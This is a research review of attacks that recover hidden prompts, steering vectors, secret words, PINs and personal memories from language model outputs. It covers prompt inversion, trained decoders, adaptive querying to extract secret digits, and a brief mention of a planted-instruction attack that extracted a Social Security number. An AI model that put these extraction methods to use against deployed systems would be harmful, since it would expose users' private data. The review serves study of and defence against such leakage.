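An observer who can see a token's probability can distinguish 0.12 from 0.10 on a single occasion instead of needing 3,300, provided they know what each hypothesis predicts. Someone who sees only samples has to estimate the probability by counting, and after 100 occasions the typical error of that estimate is 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 shift. Seeing the probabilities also gives the observer information about tokens too rare to turn up in the text.

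Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values also vary between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together. An observer who sees them therefore still has to average over repeated requests, though far fewer than one who sees only the text.

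The same researchers compared the two kinds of access directly. They made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise to the weights, and tested whether an outsider could distinguish each version from its original. Their own method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities. It scored 0.915 with ten requests to each model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that compares sampled replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, running the first method hourly would cost $0.14 a year, and the second $146. A third method, which grades sampled answers to 100 algebra questions, scored 0.878 but would cost $332. So text alone can sometimes do nearly as well if the observer buys enough of it. All three methods detect only that a model has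 changed, which is much easier than finding out how it changed.

An observer who can't see the probabilities can also detect small changes with fewer samples by choosing the prompt well. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and then set the temperature close to zero. The program divides logits by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change adds 0.01 to one token's logit. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an observer would need about 550,000 samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and about 60 samples are enough. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the model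 gives the same answer before and after it.

Such prompts were easy to find on most commercial services. The method matched the best techniques that use log-probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. It analyses only the first token of each reply, which avoids the problem of dependence. The observer must be able to write the prompts and set the temperature, and someone who only receives an assistant's emails can do neither.

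### Recovering whole prompts

Language model inversion means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's output. There are far too many possible prompts to score one by one, so researchers train a second model, called an inverter, on many pairs of prompts and outputs.

Morris and colleagues introduced the task for token probabilities in 2023. They trained an inverter on about 2.3 million instructions, each paired with Llama-2 7B's probability distribution for the next token. From that one distribution, the inverter recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word, and 23% when the target was the chat version of the model. An inverter trained on the chat model's sampled text recovered none exactly, although it often got the topic and many of the words. The probability-based inverter needed nearly the whole distribution. It reconstructed prompts poorly when the researchers blanked out most of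 the probabilities, even if they kept the largest ones.

A distribution over 100,000 tokens is awkward to collect and store, and an inverter that uses a whole sequence of them would need many. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, got around this with a fact about how models compute logits. The model's final internal state is a list $h$ of perhaps a few thousand numbers. To get the logit of token $i$, the model multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight for that token and adds up the results, which is written $u_i = w_i \cdot h$. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

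$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = u_i - u_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

Each log ratio therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown state. If the state has $D$ numbers, $D$ independent equations determine it, and the state determines every other probability.

A toy model shows the redundancy. Its state is two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are $h_1$, $h_2$, 0 and $-(h_1+h_2)$. The log of the ratio of the probability of "all" to that of "your" is $h_1$, and the same calculation for "the" and "your" gives $h_2$. These two values are enough to calculate the probability of "that".

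This compression is lossless if the probabilities are exact. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities contain all the information in the distribution. An observer without the weights $w_i$ can't solve for the state itself, only for a linear transformation of it. The transformation is the same every time, so an inverter can learn to work with it.

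For someone who has the model's weights, the internal states can reveal even more. Nikolaou and colleagues used the internal states of GPT-2 Small to reconstruct its prompts exactly, one token at a time. But their procedure uses the states at the positions of the prompt's own tokens, and a customer of an online service normally sees distributions only from the end of the prompt onward.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found approximately the same low-rank structure in longer stretches of text. They built large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for the model's logits after various continuations, and found that combinations of relatively few rows could approximate the rest. They also generated a sensible reply to one prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. An observer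 might therefore learn how a model would respond to a prompt without submitting it, even if the service blocks that prompt.

Nazir and colleagues used the compression to give their inverter the distributions from up to 64 successive steps of a reply. The table shows the share of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word. The text-only method is output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024.

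| Hidden prompts | One distribution (2023) | Text only (2024) | Up to 64 distributions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, similar to the training data | 23% | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | 7% | 1% | 13% |

The paper's most striking result is the jump from 17% to 60% of code prompts recovered, but this compares a method that uses text with one that uses probabilities. The best earlier method that also used probabilities recovered 8%. Most of the improvement over that method comes from using more steps, since the new inverter recovered only 3% when given a single distribution. A reply tends to repeat or paraphrase parts of its prompt, so the distributions at later steps contain information that is hard to extract from the first. In one example, the inverter could identify "afraid" in the prompt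 once the reply reached "fear".

The recovery rates overstate the risk to a secret unrelated to the reply, because the hidden prompt in these tests is the request that the reply answers. System prompts, which a model usually follows without restating, were much harder to recover. On one collection, the inverter scored 7.7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, compared with 79 for general instructions.

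An inverter that uses probabilities also transfers less well to other models than one that uses only text. When Nazir and colleagues applied their inverter to Mistral 7B Instruct without retraining it, it scored 38 out of 100 for matching individual tokens, while the text-only method scored 61. Morris and colleagues saw a similar drop within one model family, from 78 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to 55 on the 13-billion-parameter version. A distribution contains many details specific to the model that produced it, and an inverter that relies on those details does worse when they change.

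Inverters also need a lot of training data to use the extra information. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, retrained the 2023 method and output2prompt on 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets. The 2023 method, which used one distribution, recovered almost no prompts exactly and scored 21 on BLEU. Output2prompt, which used replies of up to 256 tokens, recovered 4% exactly and scored 35. Their own text-only method reuses the target model's weights as part of the inverter and needs about 80% less data to match such results. *PTP* (July 2026) described another text-only approach, which trains a model on reversed text to predict the previous token, so that it can write backwards from a reply to its prompt.

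### Recovering a steering vector

The inversion experiments compare inverters that differ in design and training as well as in what they see. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of seeing probabilities. It held the texts and the model fixed and changed only whether the observer saw sampled tokens or full probability distributions. The hidden information was a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour.

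The researchers first found a vector that made a model answer "cat" to 50 questions, and kept the vector small. They did the same for dogs, eagles, lions and ravens. The model with the vector added, called the teacher, then wrote sequences of numbers that never mentioned animals. The student was a copy of the original model with a vector of zeros in the same place. They trained only this vector on the number sequences and measured how closely its direction came to match the teacher's.

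They did this in two ways. With sampled tokens, they adjusted the vector to maximise the probability of the numbers the teacher wrote. This resembles the likelihood ratio test, except that the candidates are all vectors of 3,584 numbers. With full distributions, they minimised the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions at each position in the same sequences.

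How well either method works depends on how strongly the vector affects the numbers. The Fisher matrix, $F$, measures this sensitivity for small changes. It combines how much each logit responds to a change in the vector with how much the resulting change in logits alters the probabilities. If the teacher's and student's vectors differ by a small amount $v$, the average KL divergence between their distributions is about

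$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top} F v$$

This extends the earlier rule about squared shifts to thousands of directions. A change noticeably alters the number sequences in directions where $F$ is large, but barely alters them in directions where $F$ is small, which the researchers call flat, even if it strongly affects answers about cats.

The adjustment proceeds in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the match. If $\Delta_T$ is the teacher's vector and $\Delta_S$ is the student's, that direction is approximately

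$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \xi$$

The term $\xi$ is sampling noise, which arises because one sampled token only roughly indicates the distribution it came from. Over $N$ tokens, its average is zero and its covariance, which describes its size in each direction, is about $F/N$. Seeing the full distributions removes this noise.

In both methods, the first step therefore points toward $F\Delta_T$ instead of $\Delta_T$. It exaggerates the sensitive directions and nearly removes the flat ones. With plenty of data, the two methods' first steps were almost identical and equally poor guides to the teacher's vector. From that step alone, sampling noise would seem not to matter.

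Further training steps undo the distortion. The student matches the teacher in the sensitive directions first. Most of the remaining error is then in the flat directions, which later steps slowly correct. After 10,000 steps of training on full distributions from only 500 number sequences, the student had recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the most sensitive group of directions and 77% in the flattest.

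With sampled tokens, the same process magnifies the noise. Take a direction in which the sensitivity is $\lambda$. The noise there has a variance of $\lambda/N$, and undoing the distortion means dividing by $\lambda$, which turns the variance into

$$\frac{\lambda/N}{\lambda^2} = \frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

A direction with a hundredth of the sensitivity therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same accuracy. With 500 sequences of sampled tokens, the student's error fell for about 100 steps and then rose. By step 1,000 it was 2.8 times what it would have been if the vector had stayed at zero. With 1,000 sequences the error started rising after 190 steps, and with 2,000 it started after 330. Even with tens of thousands of sequences of sampled tokens, the student did much worse than it did with full distributions for a few hundred sequences.

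To test whether large samples helped because they covered more varied situations, the researchers drew repeated replies to the same 500 prompts. This worked as well as using new prompts. The original 500 already contained enough information to identify the vector, and the extra replies averaged out the noise.

The same calculation explains why some traits are harder to recover than others. More of each animal vector lay in flat directions in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen2.5-7B, and recovery was correspondingly worse in Gemma. A hidden trait that barely affects a certain kind of text is hard to recover from samples of it, so an observer who can choose the task should look for one that the trait affects more.

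The conditions in this experiment were unusually favourable to the observer, who had the original model's weights, knew that the trait was a single small vector, and knew which layers contained it. The observer also had full distributions over the vocabulary, whereas commercial services return only 5 to 20 log-probabilities per token, if they return any. Chen and colleagues did not test traits that come from a system prompt or from retraining all of a model's weights, which may involve larger changes that the linear approximation doesn't describe.

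## Can a secret in the prompt be recovered from unrelated text?

In 2026, three research groups put secrets in language models' prompts, asked the models for text about something else, and tried to recover the secrets from that text. All three did much better than chance with some models. Their observers ranged from a reader comparing two short stories to an attacker with a copy of the model's weights.

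The experiments followed an earlier finding about words that models had not been asked to hide. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) described what they called semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt shifts the output toward its own meaning. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". For each prompt, they compared the continuation with one from a prompt without the irrelevant word, and measured which was closer to that word in meaning. Without leakage, each would be closer half the time. In all 13 models, the continuation from the prompt with the word was closer in 61% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

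A word apparently only needs to be in the context to affect the model's output. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage depends on the model building a profile of a person, such as someone who likes yellow. The prompts mentioned one person's tastes and asked about somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt concerned a single person. The effect also appeared in the next-token distributions of four models without conversational tuning. Saying that someone walked past a cosmetics store or a hardware store shifted the odds between "She" and "He" as the next word, and the average shift was 81% as large as when the person shopped there.

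### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West published their test of secrecy in May 2026. They put one of 15 words, such as "violin" or "entropy", in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The stories averaged about 450 words. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They showed every pair in both orders because some models chose the first story about three quarters of the time. In a second test, one of the two stories was written without a secret word. In a third, the reading model saw a single story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

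No story contained its secret word, but most of the models gave it away through settings and imagery.

| Model | Chose between two secrets | Chose between secret and no secret | Named the word within 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 71.1% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 80.2% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 69.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 74.0% | 8 of 30 |
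| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 48.5% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 41.8% | 1 of 30 |

A reader who picks correctly between two secrets 79% of the time has gained about a quarter of the 1 bit needed to settle the choice. Naming the word is much harder, because picking one out of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, or 10 if the reader gets 20 guesses. Yet Opus named the word for almost half of its own stories. In one, an old man climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the reader guessed "lighthouse" on the first try. The reader needed nine guesses to get "cactus" from a story about a drive to a greenhouse full of succulents. The amount leaked therefore ranges from nearly everything about the secret in some stories to very little in others.

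GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 50%. A reader who is wrong more often than chance has still picked up a trace of the secret, because someone who knew about the tendency could reverse the answers. GPT-5.4 always chose correctly when the word was "entropy" and never when it was "bracket". Both models probably scored below 50% because they suppress the secret's themes. The evidence for Gemini is weak, since its score is barely distinguishable from chance.

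The 420 comparisons behind most of the scores in the first column also overstate the amount of data. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and each pair is counted four times, once for each combination of two orders and two words to look for. One unusually revealing story therefore affects 56 comparisons. The paper's very small p-values should be larger, because they are calculated as if every comparison were independent. The finding does not depend on them, because it recurred with a different set of 15 nouns, drawn at random from a list of common English words. The four models that leaked most scored between 60% and 70% on those nouns, which included "pair" and "processing", words that suggest fewer scenes than "lighthouse" does.

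Leakage rose when the secret was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek and from 42% to 56% for GPT-5.4.

Leakage also rose with model size. It was undetectable in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the score reached 84% in one with 70 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, the score was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of the prompt and write more varied text, so a slight influence from the secret can decide between two equally good story ideas. Larger models are probably also better at reading, and each model normally read its own stories, so better reading may explain part of the rise. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes a similar but less regular pattern that Veronika Smilga found in semantic leakage, where smaller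 models generally leaked less but some middle sizes leaked more than the trend would predict.

### Secret numbers in lists

A secret number is easier to study precisely than a secret word, because an observer can list every candidate. Bhardwaj and colleagues, in November 2026, applied the likelihood method to Qwen3-8B's lists of ten random even numbers. The observer, who has the model's weights, scores each candidate PIN $s$ by the average log-probability per token that it gives to a list:

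$$\ell(y;s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid c(s),\, y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is the list, $T$ is its length in tokens and $c(s)$ is the prompt with $s$ in it. With several lists, the observer adds up the scores and picks the PIN with the highest total.

In the simplest test, the prompt contained one of four PINs or no PIN at all, and the observer had a single list. The method identified the right condition for 193 of 250 lists, or 77.2%, against 20% by chance. Copying does not explain this, because only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN. Accuracy stayed above 73% even when the researchers discarded every list with the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. But the four PINs included 1234 and 3141 (the first digits of pi), which are far more common in ordinary text than most four-digit numbers and might affect the model more, so a search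 through all 10,000 PINs is a better test.

Scoring every PIN on 20 lists would take 200,000 runs of the model per secret, so the researchers used a search that builds a shortlist of roughly 250 to 320 PINs and scores only the shortlisted PINs on every list. They tuned the search on 12 PINs, then ran it once on 50 others, with about 20 strictly filtered lists for each. It ranked the true PIN first in 24 of the 50 cases, in the top five in 36 and in the top ten in 42. A random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

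Identifying one PIN out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. If these success rates are typical, an observer who has seen the ranking has at most 4.7 bits of uncertainty left on average, even if every PIN outside the top ten is treated as equally likely. The 20 lists would therefore carry at least 8.6 bits about the PIN, or 0.43 bits each. A list of ten random even numbers in this range has an entropy of about 123 bits, so leaking well under 1% of that per list is enough to identify many PINs from 20 lists. Twenty lists identified half of the 12 tuning PINs exactly, and a single list identified none.

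Almost all the exact recoveries come from one small model, Qwen3-8B. In a test with six PINs and a no-PIN condition, where chance is 14%, a single list was enough to identify the condition 69% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 59% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44% for OLMo-2-7B. All three models therefore leak information about the PIN, but the search through 10,000 candidates found only one of six PINs for Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six for OLMo-2-7B.

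Ordinary customers of a commercial model cannot compute these likelihoods, but Fairoze and colleagues showed how to use samples instead. They described the problem as a game in which a challenger puts a random secret in a model's context. The attacker sends a limited number of permitted prompts, reads the replies and guesses whether a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no statement about the context, is true. The best strategy is a likelihood ratio test. The attacker estimates the probabilities for this test beforehand by querying the same model with known secrets.

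Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, called decoders, to read a reply and output probabilities for each digit of the secret, instead of estimating the probability of every possible reply. They trained each decoder for one of eight commercial models, and the decoders received only sampled text. For the main tests with fixed prompts, they drew 1,000 random secrets of each length and used 18 kinds of request, including number lists, recipes and sports results. The table gives the best results.

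| Length of secret | Bits needed | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 6.6 | 100% of secrets exactly right (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
| 4 digits | 13.3 | 82% of secrets exactly right (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 26.6 | 41% of individual digits right (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

The two-digit result is less surprising than it looks because every secret in the test had also appeared in training, so the decoder only had to recognise a number it had been trained on. A real attacker could also train on every two-digit secret, since there are only 100. With eight-digit secrets, most of the leakage was in the leading digits. Decoders recovered the first digit from Gemini 3.1 Pro's output every time but did much worse on later ones.

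Results varied widely between models. Decoders recovered 44% of four-digit secrets exactly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was second to Opus. Decoders for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never beat chance on secrets of four digits or more. Each figure is the best result from many combinations of prompt and decoder, so it is somewhat optimistic. To check for flaws in the procedure, the researchers retrained the same decoders on shuffled secrets, and the apparent advantage fell to 0.02 or less.

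The 82% figure also depended on the attacker choosing each prompt based on the last reply. The attacker first asked for 100 random four-digit numbers and guessed the secret's first digit from them, then asked for 100 numbers beginning with that digit, and so on for the remaining digits. With fixed prompts, exact recovery from Opus was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive method did worse than fixed prompts, at 23% compared with 44%. Preparing the adaptive attack on Opus took 50,000 random secrets and 200,000 queries, which would have cost about $5,000 at list prices. An attacker would pay this only once, because the same decoder can be used against every customer of that model.

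An exact recovery rate of 82% implies that the replies carried at least 10 of the secret's 13.3 bits. The attacker read about 400 numbers, while Bhardwaj and colleagues' observer read about 200. This comparison does not show that sampled text is a better source than token probabilities, because the two studies used different models and requests, and only one attacker could adapt the questions.

The attack with planted instructions, which Fairoze and colleagues kept separate from these results, often extracted a Social Security number from an assistant.

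### Personal facts in routine messages

A user's memories are a more realistic secret than a random number. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 facts about one fictional user from CIMemories, a benchmark for how models handle personal information. They put random subsets of these facts in Claude Opus 4.6's context and gave it routine writing tasks, such as an email explaining changes in the user's productivity. They trained a small language model on such outputs to judge whether each fact had been in the context. For comparison, they prompted DeepSeek-R1, a larger general-purpose model, to read the same outputs for their meaning and look for explicit use of a memory.

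The researchers measured advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, which is zero for guessing. The trained model had an advantage of 0.319 and the judge 0.058. This gap exaggerates the difference in their ability because the judge seldom reported a memory. It detected 8.2% of the memories with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, while the trained model detected 63.8% with a false alarm rate of about 32%. When the researchers made the trained model as cautious as the judge, it detected 14.0% of the memories, 1.7 times as many as the judge.

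With a 32% false alarm rate, a positive answer from the trained model only doubles the odds that the memory was in the context. If a fact is equally likely to be present or absent, an answer provides about 0.07 bits of information on average. That is enough to show that irrelevant memories influence the text, but one email reveals little about a particular person.

Some of the trained model's success also comes from text that openly reveals the memory. In one email, Opus wrote that the user had taken four days off for court appearances, and both methods detected that memory. Only the trained model detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never discusses. Given the number of false alarms, this one detection could be luck. The more serious weakness is that every result comes from one user profile, so it is unknown whether a model trained on one person's memories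 would work on another's.

### Why the output has to vary

A secret cannot leak through text that would have been the same without it. In Holtzman and West's test with short jokes, accuracy was between 46% and 55% for every model. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for numbers from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9999, it wrote almost the same list with every PIN, and the five-way accuracy fell from 77% to 20%, the chance rate.

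Length alone isn't enough to make a text leak, although a longer text gives a model more chances to vary. Jokes with a long set-up were as long as the stories, and Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked roughly as much in them, at 72% and 70%. Five-paragraph essays were only slightly shorter, yet only Llama 4 of the five models clearly leaked in them. With "violin" as its secret, it chose to write about live music. The others scored between 45% and 53%, perhaps because an essay's fixed structure leaves fewer choices open. Longer number lists didn't leak more either. Bhardwaj and colleagues could identify the condition from 65% of lists of 32 numbers, compared with 77% of the lists of ten even numbers.

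The text also has to vary in ways that the secret can influence. With two-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues found that lists and grids of two-digit numbers leaked most, while creative paragraphs leaked almost nothing. A creative paragraph can vary widely, but few of the choices in it depend on whether the secret is 47 or 74. A secret such as "violin", however, can affect the characters, setting and plot.

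Another of Fairoze and colleagues' tests is harder to explain this way. They gave six models a one-digit secret and 178 real chatbot requests, deleted every digit from the replies, and trained decoders to recover the secret from what was left. One decoder used only the length of a reply, one used 22 features of its style, and one used an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. For Opus, the embedding decoder recovered the secret digit 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length decoder recovered it 41% of the time. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

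This is the best evidence in the three studies for recovering a number from text that has nothing to do with numbers. The task was easier than the two-digit one, since one digit takes only 3.3 bits and the decoders had seen all ten values in training. With only 80 test cases, the margin of error on the 61% is about 11 percentage points either way. Even so, it is unclear why a secret digit would change the meaning or length of a reply to an ordinary request, or why creative paragraphs leaked so little in the other test.

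### Which readers can recover the secret

A different model could often easily recognise the secret words in stories. Opus chose correctly 87% of the time when it read DeepSeek's stories, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek scored 67% on Opus's stories, so the reader's skill seems to matter more than whether it wrote the text. All these models learned from books and websites that associate lighthouses with spiral staircases and great lenses. A reader who knows that association can use it without knowing anything about how the writer computed its probabilities. People should be able to do this too, although Holtzman and West did not formally test human readers.

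*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), a game with deliberate hints, supports the idea that many readers can pick up clues based on meaning. A model sees up to 12 words, one of them secret, and writes a message of a few words to show an ally that it knows the secret word. Three other models then tried to guess the word from the message. The ranking of writers by how much their messages gave away was almost the same whichever model guessed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Individual human readers guessed the word 45% of the time, against 8% by chance. Because the writers meant to give hints, the game is evidence of how well others can read such clues, not of how often they appear by accident.

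Thematic clues can still fail to carry over. Opus and DeepSeek scored only 43% and 50% on GPT-5.4's stories.

Putting the PIN 8675 in Qwen3-8B's prompt makes some number tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely when the model lists even numbers. No common knowledge connects the PIN with such a list, so these shifts depend on Qwen's particular weights, and another model's weights produce different ones. An observer who scores Qwen's lists with another model therefore gets wrong predictions for every candidate PIN, and more lists do not correct the error. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B to score lists from Qwen3-8B, both fell well short of the 69% that Qwen reached on its own lists.

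An attacker without the weights can learn from samples how a secret shifts a particular model's output, as Fairoze and colleagues did by training decoders. These decoders also worked partly on other models. Two-digit secrets start at 6.6 bits of uncertainty. On Opus's replies, a decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced this to 4.9 bits, and a decoder of the same type trained on Opus reduced it to 4.2. Five of the eight models seemed to share some statistical patterns, but transfer to the other three failed. One plausible shared pattern is avoiding the secret number itself, which would leave a similar gap in lists from any model that does it.

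*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* provides further evidence that an attacker may not need the same model. The attack uses a weaker substitute model to infer hidden context from a stronger model's answers to harmless questions. With ordinary outputs alone, it succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that handle both images and text. With partial inside access, it succeeded up to 100% of the time on those models and on text-only ones. These are best cases, and success depends on how many possible contexts the attacker must distinguish. Still, they are evidence against a general rule that statistical traces can be decoded only with the original model. Bhardwaj and colleagues' support for such a rule is limited to number lists and three small models.

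### From test prompts to real ones

In all the attacks on numbers, the observer knows what kind of secret to look for. Bhardwaj and colleagues' observer knows that it is a four-digit PIN, and Fairoze and colleagues' attacker needs the exact number of digits, because a decoder trained for four cannot output five. Neither method has an obvious way to handle a secret that could be any sentence. PINs that people choose might be easier to recover than the random secrets in these experiments, because people often pick dates and other patterns, which leaves fewer than 13.3 bits to find.

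The test prompts were also unusually simple. Most contained little besides the secret and instructions that named it as something to protect. Fairoze and colleagues tried a harder version, in which the secret was one line of a memory file and six other numbers appeared in a biography of the user. For two-digit secrets, the exact recovery rate from Opus was 3%, compared with 38% when the prompt announced the secret as a code and contained only three other numbers. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 1%, compared with 49%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it barely changed, at 60% compared with 54%.

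They repeated the comparison with four-digit secrets on Opus and Gemini. In the easiest condition, the decoders recovered at most 2.3% of the secrets exactly, which is over 200 times the chance rate but far below 82%. In the hardest condition, they recovered 0.3% for Opus and 1.2% for Gemini. The presence of other numbers may not explain the whole gap from 82%, since that figure came from an attacker who could adapt each prompt.

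## Why does trying to hide a secret leave a trace, and what reduces it?

A model told to protect the number 47 tends to avoid writing it, even in a list of random numbers where 47 would normally appear sometimes. An observer who notices that 47 is missing learns something about the secret. Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance "suppression" and propose that it caused secret numbers to leak in their experiments.

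### The gap where the secret should be

They measure suppression by comparing how often a model writes the secret with how often it would appear by chance:

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

Here $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the model's $N$-digit numbers that equal the secret, and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is $10^{-N}$. If the secret is 47, the chance rate is 1%, so 10,000 random two-digit numbers should include it about 100 times. Suppression is 1 if the model never writes 47 and 0 if it writes it 100 times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, equivalent to 37 appearances, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, equivalent to 31.

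The absence of the secret alone reveals little. If a model never writes a two-digit secret and draws evenly from the other 99 numbers, each number it writes gives an observer log₂(100/99), or 0.0145 bits. The observer would need at least 458 numbers to collect the 6.6 bits that identify the secret. The absence of a four-digit secret from a reply of 100 numbers gives only 0.014 bits. Yet the adaptive attack that recovered 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets had to get the first digit right from one such reply. Opus must therefore distort its choice of many other numbers too, perhaps by avoiding those that begin with the same digit as the secret. The secret's absence reveals more at the last step of that attack, when the attacker requests 100 numbers that begin with the three digits already guessed, because only ten numbers fit and a missing one is easy to notice.

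### Testing the explanation

If suppression causes the leakage, numbers the model isn't suppressing should not leak. Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect one. Their decoders often recovered the protected number from the leakier models, but output each of the others only about as often as expected by chance. A decoder trained to find the protected number would presumably seldom output another one anyway, so counts of what the models themselves wrote are better evidence. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than its neighbours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

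Models that suppress more should also leak more. Across the eight commercial models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, but this mostly reflects the difference between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, and three data points are too few to draw a conclusion from. Opus suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more. An observer still had 4.2 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret with Opus, compared with 5.5 bits with GPT-5.4. The mismatch would make sense if the suppression measure, which counts only the secret, misses much of the distortion in the probabilities of other numbers.

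The wording of the secrecy instruction had a large effect on some models. The researchers trained each decoder on replies written under one standard instruction, then tested it on replies written under four others. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. For Opus, the decoder got 43% right under the standard instruction and 64% under a long formal policy that forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode the "protected value". It got 5% under the short instruction "The secret is {secret}. Keep it private", with the number filled in. For GPT-5.4, the decoder got 62% under the formal policy and 17% under the short instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed its secret almost completely under every wording, and the decoder read between 66% and 71% of its digits.

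These percentages come from only ten secrets. The low scores could also mean that the short instruction leaves a different trace, which a decoder trained on the standard instruction can't read. But a mismatch between training and test would normally lower a decoder's accuracy, so the mismatch can't easily explain why the formal policy raised accuracy. The researchers also found, without using a decoder, that casual wordings produced almost no suppression in Opus.

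Leakage also grew during the training of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages. With a two-digit secret in the prompt, the observer's remaining uncertainty fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits for the finished one. Training on example answers accounted for 0.98 bits of this drop, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers accounted for another 0.52. Training on human preferences between answers made almost no difference. More training in following instructions went with more leakage, as the suppression account predicts. But the base model already leaked more than half of the secret's 6.64 bits, so something else, such as a tendency to copy numbers from the prompt, probably contributes.

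### Writing away from the secret

Something similar happens with secret words in stories. Holtzman and West strengthened the instruction not to reveal the word by telling the model to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with it. The reader still had to pick which of two stories went with a given word.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to hide it actively | Active hiding, with the reader's answers reversed |
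|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

Under the stronger instruction, the reader chose the wrong story most of the time for every model except DeepSeek. The models had avoided the secret so strongly that the other story looked like a better match. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives at over ninety miles an hour. An observer who knows a model does this can reverse the reader's answers. GPT-5.4 had looked like one of the safest models because each choice between two of its ordinary stories gave an observer only about 0.02 bits. The stronger instruction raised this to about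 0.57 bits.

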